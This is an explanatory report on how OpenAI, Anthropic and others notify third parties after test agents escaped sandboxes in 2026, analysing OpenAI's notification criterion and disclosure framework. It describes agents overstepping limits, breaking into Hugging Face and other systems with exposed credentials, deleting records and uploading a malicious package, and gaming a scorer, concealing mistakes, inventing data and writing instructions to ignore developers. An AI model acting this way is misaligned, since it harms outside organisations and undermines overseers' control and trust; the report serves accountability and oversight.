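# When AI developers tell third parties that a model has affected them

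## Why did AI developers have to notify organisations they had no dealings with?

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. Developers run very large numbers of agents before they release a model. In a training run, the developer gives the agents tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In an evaluation run, the developer measures what the model can already do. Both normally happen in a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that limits which code an agent can run and whether its actions reach the outside world.

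Misaligned behaviour is model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. A familiar form is reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the task. As long as the agent stays in its sandbox, this is only the developer's problem. During 2026, several developers found that their agents had escaped their sandboxes and reached the systems of third parties, meaning people or organisations affected by a model they neither built nor use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since said whom it will notify after such events, starting with cases where a model may have bypassed a third party's security controls or impaired an online service. A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others, had made the need for notification clear.

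### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that block such work in its public products, because it wanted to know the most that its models could do. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

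The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exploited flaws in a service inside OpenAI's research systems and reached the internet. There they found login credentials that people had left exposed, and they used these along with further flaws to break into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI estimates that they went from a single process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

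The best outside estimate of the scale comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

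Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own, closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had checked that its published software was clean. It knew that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, but not which model was behind it, and it was still working out whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

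According to a later account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to a related test called CyberGym. The only customer records they read were operational metadata about search queries. Hugging Face itself lost more, including source code and the keys to its private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

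Nobody at OpenAI had yet linked the breach to the company. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run and to an outside account where agents had been storing files, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When OpenAI got in touch about them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and that its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI told Hugging Face so that day and publicly acknowledged its responsibility on 21 July.

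The first explanation was partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July statement that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI likewise wrote in its August summary that many agents already had the right answer but saw a risk that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained.

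Other developers soon reported similar incidents. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked during testing, one that a Meta model hacked and three that Google's Gemini hacked. It also lists an OpenAI agent's entry into a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. Anthropic found its three cases only by reviewing more than 141,000 past evaluation runs. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) added that two outside testers had seen its models exceed the intended limits of a test.

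### What an affected organisation cannot find out alone

Hugging Face is in one respect a poor example of a third party that needs a notice, because it already knew that someone had broken in. It also had OpenAI as a customer. The others that the agents reached in the same week may not have known of a break-in or had any dealings with OpenAI. From 9 to 13 July, agents used somebody's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" to hold stolen credentials and attack files. They also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running there, but Modal's own platform was unharmed. By 28 July OpenAI had counted four accounts on four services in connection with the incident, and a few more from other evaluations. On two of the four, the agents had only read what was there.

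An intruder who logs in with a valid password and changes nothing looks much like the account's owner, so the owner may never learn of the intrusion unless the developer or the service tells them. OpenAI's review also found that agents on unrelated tasks had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure covers only the July intrusion.

An organisation that detects an intrusion may still not know whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, using a model on its own machines because commercial models had refused to process the attack data. Its public guess was still only that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its restrictions broken or an open model that had none. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted on 20 July that the company had not yet publicly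 attributed the attack. The OpenAI server name in its evidence was a strong hint, but a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. Identifying whose agent it was required matching evidence from inside both companies.

Outsiders face the same difficulty. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. According to the Associated Press, Transluce said the attempts resembled activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link the attempts to the company.

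These gaps matter because the affected organisation has decisions to make, and the developer's logs bear on most of them:

- **Credentials.** Hugging Face advised its users in general to replace their access tokens, as a precaution. A developer that can see what its agents collected can say which credentials are at risk.
- **Data.** The agents did more than read. In one case they encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. They also modified a private code repository and opened a draft change to it, which never went into use. The victim has to find every such copy and alteration, and the agents' own records are the obvious place to look.
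- **Its own users.** Hugging Face had promised to contact affected parties directly as required, which it could do only once it knew who they were.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until after the alert of 19 July.

The value of a notice depends on who receives it. By 20 July Hugging Face had contained the attack, warned its users and gone to the police, so OpenAI mostly gave it the attacker's identity and a way to check its findings. A small firm without a security team, or a person whose old password was exposed online, would probably gain far more. Such a party is also harder to reach, since the developer may not know whom to contact.

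### Four kinds of communication

Several kinds of message about the incident went out in July. A notice is a direct message from the developer to an affected third party. Public disclosure is available to everyone and may or may not name the affected party. A regulatory report goes to a public authority. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling a software maker about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before making it public.

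| Communication | Recipient | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The affected third party | OpenAI to Hugging Face on 20 July; OpenAI also said on 28 July that it was notifying the owners of other services |
| Public disclosure | Everyone | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Regulatory report | A public authority | Hugging Face to law enforcement, by 16 July |
| Coordinated vulnerability disclosure | The maker of the flawed software | OpenAI to JFrog, from 6 July |

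The last row is the one most easily confused with a notice. JFrog makes Artifactory, the software that the agents exploited inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI told JFrog about a first flaw on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and about others later. JFrog released a fix and told customers who run their own copies to upgrade, according to its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). None of this informed Hugging Face of anything. Unlike a notice, which concerns something that has happened to a particular party, a flaw report concerns a product and everyone who uses it, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

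OpenAI had written rules for reporting flaws well before the incident. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers reports to software vendors and open-source maintainers. It makes first reports private by default, does not commit to a strict publication date and states that it gives no one any rights. It has no procedure for telling an organisation that an agent has been inside its systems.

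The regulatory report in this case came from the victim, Hugging Face. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the incident. Developers therefore had to notify other organisations for practical reasons more than legal ones. Reporting an incident to an authority also does not ensure that other affected parties hear of it, because the authority may have no reason, or no power, to pass the report on.

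Public disclosure informs an affected party only if that party reads it and recognises itself. Hugging Face would have recognised itself easily in OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which named it. OpenAI's technical report withholds the real name of "Organization 1", so the user whose account on that platform was used to store stolen credentials could not have learned this from the report. Anthropic also did not name the three organisations its models had hacked, but said it had contacted them. Leaving names out can spare victims embarrassment or further attacks, but the developer then has to notify them separately.

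### Harm that nobody directed

OpenAI's August summary describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident therefore differed from misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. When a customer misuses a model, the developer is a supplier. It may see the customer's requests and the model's replies, but often little of what happens beyond them, and the customer, who knows the whole story, has every reason to hide it. In July OpenAI was the operator. It owned the agents, the test and the logs, and no customer stood between it and Hugging Face. If OpenAI had said nothing, it is hard to see who else could have told the other account holders what had happened.

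The two kinds of harm can look identical to the victim. Both of Hugging Face's guesses about the model assumed that an attacker had chosen to use it, which was reasonable given what the company could see. The difference still matters to the company's response, because a thief may sell the data or demand a ransom, while agents trying to cheat on a test are more likely to leave copies of it in strange places and do nothing more with it.

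The line between the two is less clear than OpenAI's phrase suggests. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had instructed them to attack software, with safeguards removed, in a sandbox that turned out to have a way out. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others recognised what was happening and declined to join. Schneier asks why OpenAI should not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped the lab. The Associated Press reports that industry critics similarly blame many of the incidents on security lapses at the companies that build the models. Calling the harm undirected describes how it happened but does not settle who should be held responsible.

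OpenAI also expects other people to use similarly capable models to carry out attacks deliberately. The next organisation in Hugging Face's position may be targeted by a developer's customer, and the developer would then have much less information when deciding whether to warn it.

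## What does OpenAI promise to tell affected parties and the public?

OpenAI made two commitments in September 2026. On 16 September it published a framework for telling the public about misaligned behaviour. On 25 September it explained which third parties it was notifying directly, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running account of the incidents with entries for July, August and September. The notification rule is about a sentence long, but it determines whether an affected organisation hears from OpenAI at all.

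### The notification criterion, clause by clause

The fullest report of the criterion is Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI is identifying and notifying third parties on a rolling basis, starting with cases in which:

- its models may have bypassed a third party's security controls;
- its models may have impaired the availability of an online service; or
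- misaligned behaviour had a negative impact on third-party websites or services.

MeriTalk, an outlet that covers technology in the American government, reports the same grounds in slightly different words.

The security clause is the easiest to apply. A security control limits who may use a system or what they may do there, and an agent that exploits a software flaw to skip a login page has plainly bypassed one. The clause does not require damage, so OpenAI should notify the owner even if the agent only looked around. The clause is harder to apply to an agent that logs in with a password somebody left in a public code repository. A strict reader could argue that the agent bypassed nothing, because the login page accepted a valid password. OpenAI probably does not read the clause that strictly. It lists the use of exposed credentials among the activities it has found, and on 28 July it had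 already said that it would keep notifying service owners about such logins.

A website is available when the people it is meant for can use it normally. An agent can impair availability without getting past any security control, by sending a public site more requests than it can handle. The availability clause covers this harm, which the security clause would miss. Neither Newsroom America nor MeriTalk mentions a threshold, so a page that loaded slowly for ten minutes and a service that went down for a week would both seem to qualify.

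The negative-impact clause is broader and vaguer. It applies only to misaligned behaviour, so it may not cover an agent that causes trouble while following its instructions, for example by downloading an entire archive because its task required it. The clause also covers only harm to websites and services, so it does not cover harm to a person whose private photograph ends up on a website.

The words "may have" reduce the evidence OpenAI needs before it sends a notice. This is sensible, because a developer can see the commands its agent sent and the replies that came back, but not what happened inside the other system. An agent may report that it got into a restricted area when it only reached an error page, or may crash a service without noticing. If OpenAI had to prove a bypass first, it would often need the affected party's help, so it would have to contact that party anyway.

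OpenAI does not say how likely the bypass must be before it sends a notice. "May have" fits both a one in twenty chance and a nine in ten chance, so the number of notices could differ greatly depending on the threshold OpenAI chooses.

Both reports attach "may have" to security and availability but not to negative impact, which apparently must have actually occurred. Both are paraphrases, so their exact wording may not match OpenAI's criterion. But if OpenAI does apply the criterion this way, then before contacting a website's owner it has to judge for itself whether the site was harmed, which the owner is in a much better position to know.

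"Starting with" sets an order of work. On a generous reading, OpenAI will deal with the listed cases first and get to everyone else its agents affected later. On a narrower reading, it has committed only to the listed cases and may stop there. MeriTalk's version omits the words, which makes the list look complete. Which reading is right may determine whether OpenAI ever notifies an organisation whose site an agent probed without getting in.

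The criterion as reported lacks a deadline and a severity scale, both of which one would expect in a notification rule. "On a rolling basis" means that OpenAI sends notices as it works through its cases, so an affected party could wait a day or a year. Without a severity scale, the rule doesn't prioritize a stolen database over a defaced web page.

The criterion also leaves unclear who should be notified when an agent gets into one customer's account on a larger platform. In July, OpenAI promised to notify "service owners". The platform's owner can lock the account, but the account holder has to change the password, check the files and perhaps warn other people. Under the July wording, the account holder depends on the platform to pass the notice on.

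The criterion also sets no minimum content for a notice. A notice could give the dates, the accounts, the data the agents read and the places where they left copies, but one saying only that a model had interacted with the recipient's website in an unintended way would also satisfy the criterion. Organisations also have no stated way to ask OpenAI to check its logs, or to dispute the answer. Library and Archives Canada, for example, could use such a procedure, because Transluce found signs there of failed hacking attempts resembling those of OpenAI's agents.

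### Five categories of activity

OpenAI has published anonymised summaries of what its agents did. Newsroom America and MeriTalk both list five categories, and the table below matches them to the clauses of the criterion. This matching is an interpretation, since neither outlet reports that OpenAI has published its own.

| Category | What the agent does | Clause that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Reaches pages, data or functions that the site restricts | Security |
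| Use of exposed credentials | Logs in with passwords or access keys that somebody left in public | Security, if using a valid login counts as a bypass |
| Query or command injection | Enters text that the site's software then runs as an instruction | Security |
| Access to runtime internals | Reaches the inner workings of a running program, beyond the access intended for it | Security |
| Agent spam | Posts on a third-party site in ways that may alter its information and require cleaning up | Negative impact |

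None of the five categories is about impaired availability, even though OpenAI names it in the criterion. This may be partly because the categories describe what an agent did, while availability concerns the result. Some actions that fit the categories can still impair availability, such as an injected command that crashes a database or enough agent spam to make a small wiki unusable. But the simplest way for agents to slow down a website is to send it thousands of ordinary requests, which would fit none of the categories.

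OpenAI may have found no such case and included availability as a precaution, or it may have found some and filed them under another heading. Both outlets introduce their lists with the word "including", so there could be a category that neither mentions. An organisation whose website went down in the spring cannot tell from the five categories whether OpenAI has looked for agents that might have caused the outage.

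Agent spam is the category that extends the criterion beyond ordinary computer security. Many wikis let anyone edit their pages, so an agent can fill one with messages to other agents without exploiting a flaw or stealing a password. OpenAI says this behaviour "falls outside traditional security categories" but that it needs to address both this behaviour and traditional security problems.

OpenAI's position had changed since the summer. In its update of 28 July, the company reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had also used code paste sites, screenshot services and other public web tools. It stressed that no platform or account had been compromised in these cases. Its promise to notify service owners appeared in a separate item about accounts that agents had entered with exposed credentials. Under the September criterion, the operator of a paste site where agents had left files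 could reasonably claim a notice too.

### The review behind the notices

A criterion helps only those parties whose cases the developer finds. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity in research and evaluation runs, working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident. The review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). People could read only a small fraction of that, so OpenAI presumably uses automated searches to find cases to examine more closely.

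In July OpenAI spoke of "a small number of cases" involving exposed credentials, in addition to Hugging Face. On 25 September it said that it had notified dozens of third parties, and by 26 September the number was over 100 organisations. The increase reflects a wider search and a wider criterion, and does not show that the agents were behaving worse. These figures count notices sent, and the number of parties affected could be considerably higher because the review, which OpenAI says will need significant time and resources, is still going on.

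Working backwards from the most recent incidents makes sense if stolen credentials are still valid and logs still exist, but it means that parties affected earlier are told later. The owner of a website that agents damaged in late 2025 has to wait until the review gets that far. Many organisations delete their own logs after a few months, so the notice may arrive too late for the owner to investigate.

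OpenAI says most of the cases were minor. This is plausible, because a large number of agents can easily produce stray edits and malformed queries, but it is hard to check because the summaries are anonymous and OpenAI has not published a severity scale with them. A case may also be more serious for the recipient than it looks in OpenAI's logs.

OpenAI says it will generally withhold identifying information when this is needed to protect affected parties. OpenAI decides when that protection is needed, but recipients of a notice may publish the information themselves. *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* have named the US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission as affected, according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk asked OpenAI which organisations it had notified and what had happened, but received no reply.

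The update of 25 September also described a harm that fits the criterion poorly. Agents in OpenAI's research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services they were using. The vast majority of this data did not come from users, but in 53 instances found so far, agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, so a stranger would have needed the address to find an image, but probably not a password to open it. This happened before OpenAI introduced the safeguards described in its technical report. By 25 September the company had worked with the hosting providers to remove most of the content and was still removing the rest.

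Each of these cases affected two parties. The hosting site received material that should not have been there, and could qualify for a notice under the negative-impact clause. The person who had given OpenAI the image has arguably lost more, yet none of the clauses mentions people. This person is an OpenAI customer, but was not the one using the model when it posted the image. Newsroom America describes the removal of the images and does not mention any message to the users who had provided them. OpenAI may have other duties to its users, under privacy law for example, but the notification criterion gives them no basis for claiming a notice.

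### The criterion applied to four cases

The German wiki is the best documented of the four. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it as a message board. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI lists using public wiki pages as shared message boards as an example of agent spam, so the negative-impact clause is the natural one to apply.

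OpenAI's description of agent spam suggests that altered pages and a need for cleanup are enough to count as harm, so even a dormant site could qualify. Whether the security clause also applies depends on how the agents posted their messages. If anyone could edit the wiki, the agents had no security to bypass. Notifying the site could be difficult because a dormant wiki may have no administrator who still reads the mail.

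Agents sent over 16,500 queries to the public statistics service of UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. The service exists to let people read those statistics, so if the queries were ordinary ones, the security clause does not apply and the remaining question is whether they affected availability. That depends partly on how fast they arrived. Over a day, 16,500 queries is about one every five seconds, which would slow few public databases. Over an hour, it is between four and five a second, and if each query requires a heavy calculation, other visitors may have had to wait.

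OpenAI can see when its agents sent the queries and whether the replies became slower or turned into error messages, but only UNCTAD can see whether other users had trouble loading data at the time. On a natural reading of "may have impaired", slower replies or errors would be enough for a notice, and UNCTAD could then check its own records. Without them, the remaining argument for a notice is that thousands of automated queries had a negative impact because they cost the operator money and computing time. That argument is weak, and it would also require the agents to have been misaligned, when they may simply have been overdoing a research task.

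An agent's attempt on a US Education Department website failed. An agent that tries and fails to get past a security control has not bypassed it, so the security clause does not apply once OpenAI is sure of the failure. While OpenAI is unsure, the clause does apply, because it includes the words "may have". Oddly, a notice could therefore depend on whether OpenAI finished its analysis before or after it wrote to the department.

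Failed attempts are worth reporting anyway, because the agent may have found a weakness it failed to use, and the department's staff may have spent days investigating an apparent attack by an unknown intruder. Staff time might count as a negative impact on a service, although the phrase more naturally suggests damage to the service itself. The wording is much less ambiguous when an agent gets in, as one did at the Australian Medicare statistics portal.

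The case for a notice is weakest for the visits to two US agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, which both publish large amounts of data for anyone to use. OpenAI says that some of the affected websites belong to governments, universities and public agencies partly because research tasks often direct models towards authoritative sources. If the agents only read public pages at a normal pace, no clause applies, which seems reasonable.

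The answer changes if the agents ignored a limit on automated access. Many websites limit how many requests a visitor may make and block visitors who exceed the limit. An agent that evades such a block, for instance by switching IP addresses, has bypassed a security control, because the block restricts what visitors may do. Some sites only publish a request that automated programs stay away from certain pages. Ignoring that request is impolite and possibly misaligned, but it probably does not bypass a security control. The reports that the SEC and the Commerce Department were "affected" do not show which of these happened or establish that either agency received a notice.

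### Why the wiki stayed unreported

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki incident and had chosen not to disclose it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that, according to Reuters, the leadership had known for weeks while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

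OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The two cases were similar in that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also coordinated through an improvised message board. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) presents this similarity as the explanation for the delay.

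Each reason makes sense within the procedure it came from. OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had an established routine of investigating and informing the victim. It had treated the wiki more like a research finding. Researchers publish findings when they have learned something new, and a second example of agents using a message board is not especially new. Neither procedure required anyone to consider that a website's owner might want to know what had happened to it. A case that affected an outsider could therefore go unreported if it didn't count as a security breach and the researchers learned little from it.

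In a post on X quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, as opposed to general properties of its models. It promised a framework within weeks. Pressure came from other incidents as well as the wiki. The Business Times notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them publicly, among them an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

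### The framework for public disclosure

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in IANS, *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour*). It now intends to publish reports even when it cannot yet fully explain the behaviour or has not finished measures to prevent a repeat.

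The process starts with a member of staff. Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, investigators establish what happened and what remains unknown, whether the behaviour affected anyone outside the company, and whether public disclosure is appropriate. The question about outsiders is the one that the wiki case had shown to be missing. The reviewers then put the case on one of three tracks:

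| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed timetable |

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident can go to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree. It also reports that the framework favours transparency when the significance of an incident is uncertain. OpenAI still makes the final decision, and the published accounts describe no way for an outsider, such as the owner of an affected website, to flag a case.

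The six reports OpenAI released alongside the framework give an idea of the threshold it has in mind. Three concern behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems. In one, an unreleased model kept summaries to track its own work, and OpenAI found 27 in which the model had written instructions to ignore developer messages. In another, models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. In the third, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate.

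The other three involved outside services. A model looking for earnings figures in a California county searched public code on GitHub for exposed access keys. It used one without authorisation, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. Models also uploaded files to public hosting sites to obtain citations or image-search results. In April 2026, a group of agents told to work only with local files uploaded a workbook to the public internet to share it.

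The access key belonged to somebody, so its use seems to warrant a direct notice to the owner under the security clause as well as a public report. Fried and Sabin do not mention such a notice. The owner could hardly recognise the key from a published description of a query about earnings in California.

OpenAI cautions that the six reports are an initial set, that they do not cover all known cases or current investigations, and that they do not show how common such behaviour is. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish every odd output. It has a section on what each public report will include, but the notification criterion, as reported, has no equivalent for notices, so affected organisations currently have less idea of what they will be told than the public does.

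### When the clock starts

The targets of six and 12 business days mean little without a starting point, and neither Fried and Sabin nor Gulf News gives one. The periods could start when OpenAI discovers the behaviour, when an employee flags it, or when the reviewers assign a track. The last would be the most convenient for OpenAI, because a case could then wait indefinitely for review without missing a target.

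The dates of the first six reports show how much this could matter. Financial Express gives 9 August as the discovery date of the altered summaries. Six business days from then would have ended on 17 August and 12 on 25 August, but the report came out on 16 September. OpenAI had known about the concealed mistakes since 9 July and the misused access key since 25 May. It missed no targets in these cases, because the framework did not exist yet. But if similar delays occur between discovery and review in future, OpenAI could meet its targets and still publish months after learning of a case.

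No time limit of this kind covers the period before discovery, which can be even longer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an October 2025 test in which a model uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service so it could cite the file in its answer. This appears to be the case that Financial Express lists as discovered on 25 May 2026, in which a model uploaded a list of lakes for the same purpose. If so, about seven months passed before OpenAI noticed the incident and nearly four more before it published. The late discovery would also explain how reports on behaviour "observed in the last six months" could include an event from the previous October.

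The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets a clearer starting point for reporting. As The Next Web points out, its deadlines run from the moment the provider becomes aware of an incident. A provider has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web cites the code against OpenAI's claim that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The objection is fair for serious breaches, but it is less clear that the code would have covered messages on a dormant wiki.

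### Why third-party cases can take longer

The slow track generally applies to complex cases that involve third parties. Gulf News lists a possible need to notify a third party as one reason to put a case on this track. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident on it. Fried and Sabin add that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publishing details.

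Much of this is reasonable. In general, the affected party should hear before the public does. If an agent got into a website through a flaw that hasn't been fixed, a public report could help criminals get in the same way. The affected organisation may also hold half of the evidence, as Hugging Face did, and it may want to warn its users or talk to the police before it reads about itself in the news.

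These are reasons to delay publication but not the private notice, because an open flaw makes it more urgent to tell the owner. The framework as reported has no separate target for the private message, and the notification criterion has no deadline. OpenAI has therefore set itself targets in days for the simpler cases, many of which affect nobody outside the company, but no target for either kind of communication in the complex cases, where an outsider has most at stake. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may issue "an initial notice" before an investigation ends. In context this seems to mean a short public statement ahead of the full report, and it is optional.

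OpenAI can disclose a slow-track case quickly. It publicly acknowledged its responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion one day after matching the evidence, well inside even the six-day target. But Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. The owner of the German wiki had no such leverage. The framework makes it more likely that someone at OpenAI would ask about the wiki's owner today, but how soon anyone outside the company heard of the case would depend on how reviewers classified it. If they treated it as a complex third-party case, OpenAI could leave it unpublished for as long as it did in the summer without missing a target. If they treated it as a simple one, the public would get a report within 12 business days of whenever the clock starts.

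Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was taking this step voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. According to The Indian Express, it is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

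## What have Anthropic, Google, Meta and outside testers committed to?

OpenAI appears to be the only one of these developers with a published rule on which third parties it notifies. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has told affected parties about individual cases since July 2026 and has promised criteria for what it makes public, but it has no known written criterion for notifying third parties. Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have no known criterion either, and there is much less of a record by which to judge them.

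Developers also let other organisations test their models, and an agent in such a test may attack someone neither the developer nor the tester meant to involve. This happened in 2026 in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for Anthropic, and in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models can do.

### The break-ins Anthropic found in July

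Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day and identified three break-ins on 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and began trying to notify the three organisations. It could reach only two, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

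Anthropic was still trying to reach the third affected party when it published its account, without names, on 30 July. Waiting would have delayed the post's call for other developers to search their own tests. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it had notified all affected parties, presumably including the third.

The scope of that statement depends on who counts as affected, and the July incidents show how much people could disagree about that. All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

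In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, though its July post had not mentioned any deletion. If Anthropic discovered the deletion only after 27 July, its first notice to the company was incomplete and the company needed a second one. Anthropic said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached, so it may well have told the company about the deletion.

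In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counted the security company as one of its three affected organisations and also told the PyPI team. It did not say in July who owned the other 14 systems or whether it had told the owners. Owners would normally want to know that hostile code had run on their machines, though some of the systems may have been other automated scanners whose owners expect to run malware, and Anthropic may have been unable to identify the rest.

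The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one company's application. Anthropic counted only that company as affected. This seems sensible, since strangers constantly scan every machine on the internet and 9,000 warnings would mostly waste the recipients' time. But Anthropic has not published where it draws the line between being scanned and being affected.

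### A fourth case and a promise about publication

The measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, are mostly preventive. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors a model during a test, blocks attempts to escape or to use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests into stronger isolation. These measures should reduce the number of notices needed. The live alert could also speed up the remaining notices, because staff would learn of an intrusion as it happened rather than from old transcripts.

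US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the July incidents. The next disclosure strengthened that complaint by revealing that Anthropic's July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR's planned review, and found a fourth break-in among them.

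The incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented this. It then found a third party's machine, logged in with a password, changed the system's settings and read the personal information of someone associated with the owner.

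The owner of the machine has to fix the vulnerability, while that person may have to watch for fraud, and the owner may be embarrassed to tell them why. Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties, but it is unclear from this whether it wrote to the person or left that to the owner. OpenAI's criterion does not mention people, so it leaves a similar question open.

After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

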